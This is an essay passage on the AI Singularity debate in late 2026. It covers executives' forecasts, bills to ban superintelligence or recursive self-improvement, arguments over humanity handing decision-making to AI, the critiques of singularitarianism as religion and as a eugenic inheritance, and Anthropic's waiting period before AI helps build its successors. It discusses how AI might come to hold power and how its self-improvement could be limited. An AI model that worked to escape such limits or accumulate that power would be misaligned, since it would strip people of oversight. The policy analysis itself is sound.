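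Musk announced the Singularity again on 22 November, two days after the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge said that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," Musk wrote, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk did not define superintelligence. LeCun has the stronger argument under Vinge's 2007 definition, which requires machines to surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension, though a machine doesn't need to drive to speed up AI research.

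Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tends to avoid the word "singularity". In a 2024 essay he rejected the idea that AI would transform the world within days, because experiments take time and some problems are slow to solve even with great intelligence. He prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he judged that such systems might be only one or two years away, and that AI might build its next generation by itself on about the same schedule. In an interview a few weeks later, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he was surprised that so few people saw how near the end was. By the end, he appears to have meant the point where machines outperform people at nearly everything.

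All four men run companies that benefit from the impression that something enormous is happening, so their announcements alone are weak evidence. But they also see unreleased systems before others do. In October, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that company leaders had slightly overestimated progress, while outside experts and the public had underestimated it. The leaders' forecasts with specific dates deserve more attention than their statements about what era we are in.

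### Politicians take up the word

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a short statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fisher and Severini note that the UN Secretary-General responded within two weeks. Politicians still mostly spoke of "AI" until late 2026.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in a November note that the order does not change the legal definition of AI. So the official name now covers everything from spam filters to systems that prove theorems. Bostrom and others had used "superintelligence" to distinguish a possible future machine from existing ones, and agencies that follow the order lose an easy way to do that.

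In the same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Any ban that takes effect before superintelligence exists has to name earlier signs of it, and current systems already show some of the likely ones.

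By November, Casar's priority was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The ban targets the process that might cause runaway AI progress, but its boundary is just as hard to draw. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so legislators would have to decide how much human direction makes a project ordinary engineering.

### Should people ever hand over decisions?

Asimov's story ends with machines in charge, and in November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued over whether AI should run society. On 16 November, Altman said that a cure for cancer would be a terrible selling point if people had to live like pampered Labradors, with no say in their future. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. Axios then reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over decision-making power to superintelligent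 AI, and in many cases should.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to attribute such a view to him. According to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026), he wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or safety. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. According to the same article, he had favoured handing over to AI in life-and-death cases that February, and in 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would give people orders.

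These positions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car, and few people object to the second. Harder cases fall in between, such as setting a hospital's budget or advising a general. Suppose a manager must approve every recommendation an AI makes, and the AI is usually right for reasons the manager can't follow. Managers who overrule it will do worse than those who don't, and in time most will approve everything. People would then decide in name only, although nobody had voted to give up their power.

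Zvi argues in *AI #196* that any company planning to build superintelligence needs to explain how people will avoid handing power to it, and that if the only ways of avoiding this are even worse, perhaps nobody should build it. He thinks Anthropic isn't planning to hand over power, but only because it has no plan at all. Altman's and Wang's statements don't provide one either. A plan would have to name the decisions people will keep making even when an AI would make them better, and explain who will stop competitors from handing those decisions to AI.

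### Is it a religion in technical dress?

Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his late father's letters, music and bills. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hopes that an AI will one day combine them with DNA from the grave and other people's memories to re-create his father. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. Both groups feel out of place in a world of frail bodies, expect a new world soon, and believe that people will enter it in purified form. God guarantees the outcome in the older texts, and evolution does in the newer ones. Geraci also thought such promises help researchers win prestige and funding.

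The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn studied at a Bible college, lost her faith, and then became absorbed in Kurzweil's work. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes finding in it the promises of resurrection and eternal life that she thought she had given up. She also notes that his ideas resemble those of Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit whose scheme was similar to Julian Huxley's.

Kurzweil accepts the similarities to religion but answers that he was not looking for a substitute faith, since he began tracking trends to time his inventions. A better reply is that resemblance to a religious belief doesn't make a claim false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in the 1920s and 1930s that the universe is expanding from a tiny beginning, was a Catholic priest. Some physicists disliked the theory because it sounded like Genesis, but astronomers later found the radiation it predicted.

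The resemblance can still be a reason to distrust people's confidence. If they believe in the Singularity because they fear death, the number of believers is little evidence of whether it will happen. This suspicion can be partly tested, because wishful forecasters should place the event just before they expect to die. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in about 95 dated forecasts of AI and did not find it. But more than a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after the date of their forecast, whatever that date was, which also gives little sign of careful calculation.

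The charge of religious thinking is strongest against claims that rest mostly on hope, such as the re-creation of a dead father or a universe that wakes up, and weak against Good's argument, which anyone can examine premise by premise. It applies to pessimists as well as optimists. Amodei warns against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way, by which he means using alarming language and making extreme demands without the evidence to support them. Yet he calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable".

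### The eugenic inheritance

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, made a different charge in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym covers transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a movement for spreading minds through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and values, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They say a second wave of eugenicists replaced state control of breeding with genetic technology that parents could choose, but still ranked people by intelligence. They see the race for human-level AI as the same project. They want companies to build systems with defined purposes, which engineers can test, because they think nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything.

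Some of the history is undisputed. Julian Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society. In 1996 Bostrom wrote on the Extropians list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur in the same message. He apologised when it resurfaced in 2023.

Transhumanism's roots in eugenics prove less than Gebru and Torres suggest. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which scientists of every political view use. But values are harder to separate from their originators' purposes than methods are. So these roots matter when transhumanists say which lives are better, or when someone measures human worth by intelligence, though they have almost no bearing on whether machines will speed up research.

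The bundle also groups accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, with many effective altruists and most of Yudkowsky's followers, who want it slowed or stopped. A shared past can't explain both positions. But the proposal for testable systems doesn't depend on any of this history, and people who reject the rest of the argument could support it.

### Do the two sides disagree about technology or about history?

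Fisher and Severini call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". In each camp, some hold a strong view, that the outcome is certain or the long term unpredictable, and others hold a weak view, based on probabilities. They argue that the camps disagree less about present machines than about three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead we can sensibly forecast, and whether innovations will outpace the obstacles to further innovation. If they do, the result is a singularity. If the obstacles grow faster, progress stagnates, and if the two keep pace, progress continues steadily.

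They show that sceptics make assumptions about history too. Modis criticises Kurzweil for seeing exponentials everywhere, but he does the same with S-curves. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but about 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet. They also doubt that Bostrom escaped Kurzweil's influence by using expert surveys for his dates. In the more recent survey, only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, though Bostrom's argument about the dangers of a superintelligent machine doesn't depend on them.

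Since they published the thesis in January 2025, technical evidence has changed several people's views. The thesis cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that a machine trained on human work will not do better than humans. The Riemann proof counts heavily against that, at least in mathematics, even though a person worked on it with Claude. The thesis also cites a study of "model collapse", in which AI systems trained on their own output get worse, but models have kept improving. Patel shortened his forecast largely because of mathematics, as an earlier section described.

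Geoffrey Hinton's views only partly support the thesis. Fisher and Severini quote his remark that optimists and pessimists differ in mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". He was talking about whether AI will turn out well, and temperament may affect his view of that. Evidence changed his forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. He had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he changed his mind around 2023 after seeing what language models could do.

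Their first question now looks mostly answered for performance, if not for consciousness. Their third question remains open, but it is partly empirical, because economists can estimate how much harder each round of research becomes. Those estimates are poor, so people also rely on their sense of history. Patel and Erdil were looking at the same results in November and still disagreed by about a decade. The thesis therefore describes a gap in the evidence that may close, and the dispute is not entirely one of outlook.

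### Does belief in inevitability feed the race?

Fisher and Severini also claim that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Vinge had argued that competition would defeat any ban. Fisher and Severini add that the belief intensifies the competition, since nobody wants to come second in something that will happen regardless. Altman's 2015 message to Musk closely fits this pattern. He started from the premise that nobody could stop AI and concluded that he should help build it.

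Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026). Two months later, a METR assessment suggested that the company was moving faster. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) puts its pace at twice last year's, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that AI assistance nearly doubled the speed at which its models improve.

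On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any advanced new model to help build its successors. He had recommended waits of 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, so it rules out infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite period. The length of the wait still matters a great deal. The table assumes the extreme case in which building each model takes no time and every round doubles ability.

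| Wait after each new model | Most rounds in a year | Greatest gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | about 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

When training runs take months, a 14-day wait changes little. It would matter only if rounds became very short, and even then it would allow almost any speed that people have worried about. The longer waits would be a real limit, but a company could still use its older models in the meantime, so the feedback would slow but not stop.

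Reuters links the short wait to pressure from investors and rivals, which would fit what Fisher and Severini describe. But a company could feel that pressure without believing anything about destiny, because better models sell. The belief probably matters most in governments and when companies are founded, since people then have to justify large bets before any customers exist.

People can expect a technology soon without thinking it inevitable. Sanders and Casar want a ban because they think superintelligence may be close, and they assume that people can still prevent it. Amodei has called the transition inevitable, but he supports waiting periods that make sense only if people can choose its speed. A company that waits alone will mostly give its competitors more time, so it is useful for a government to ask whether it could tell if a rival, at home or abroad, was keeping to the same limit.
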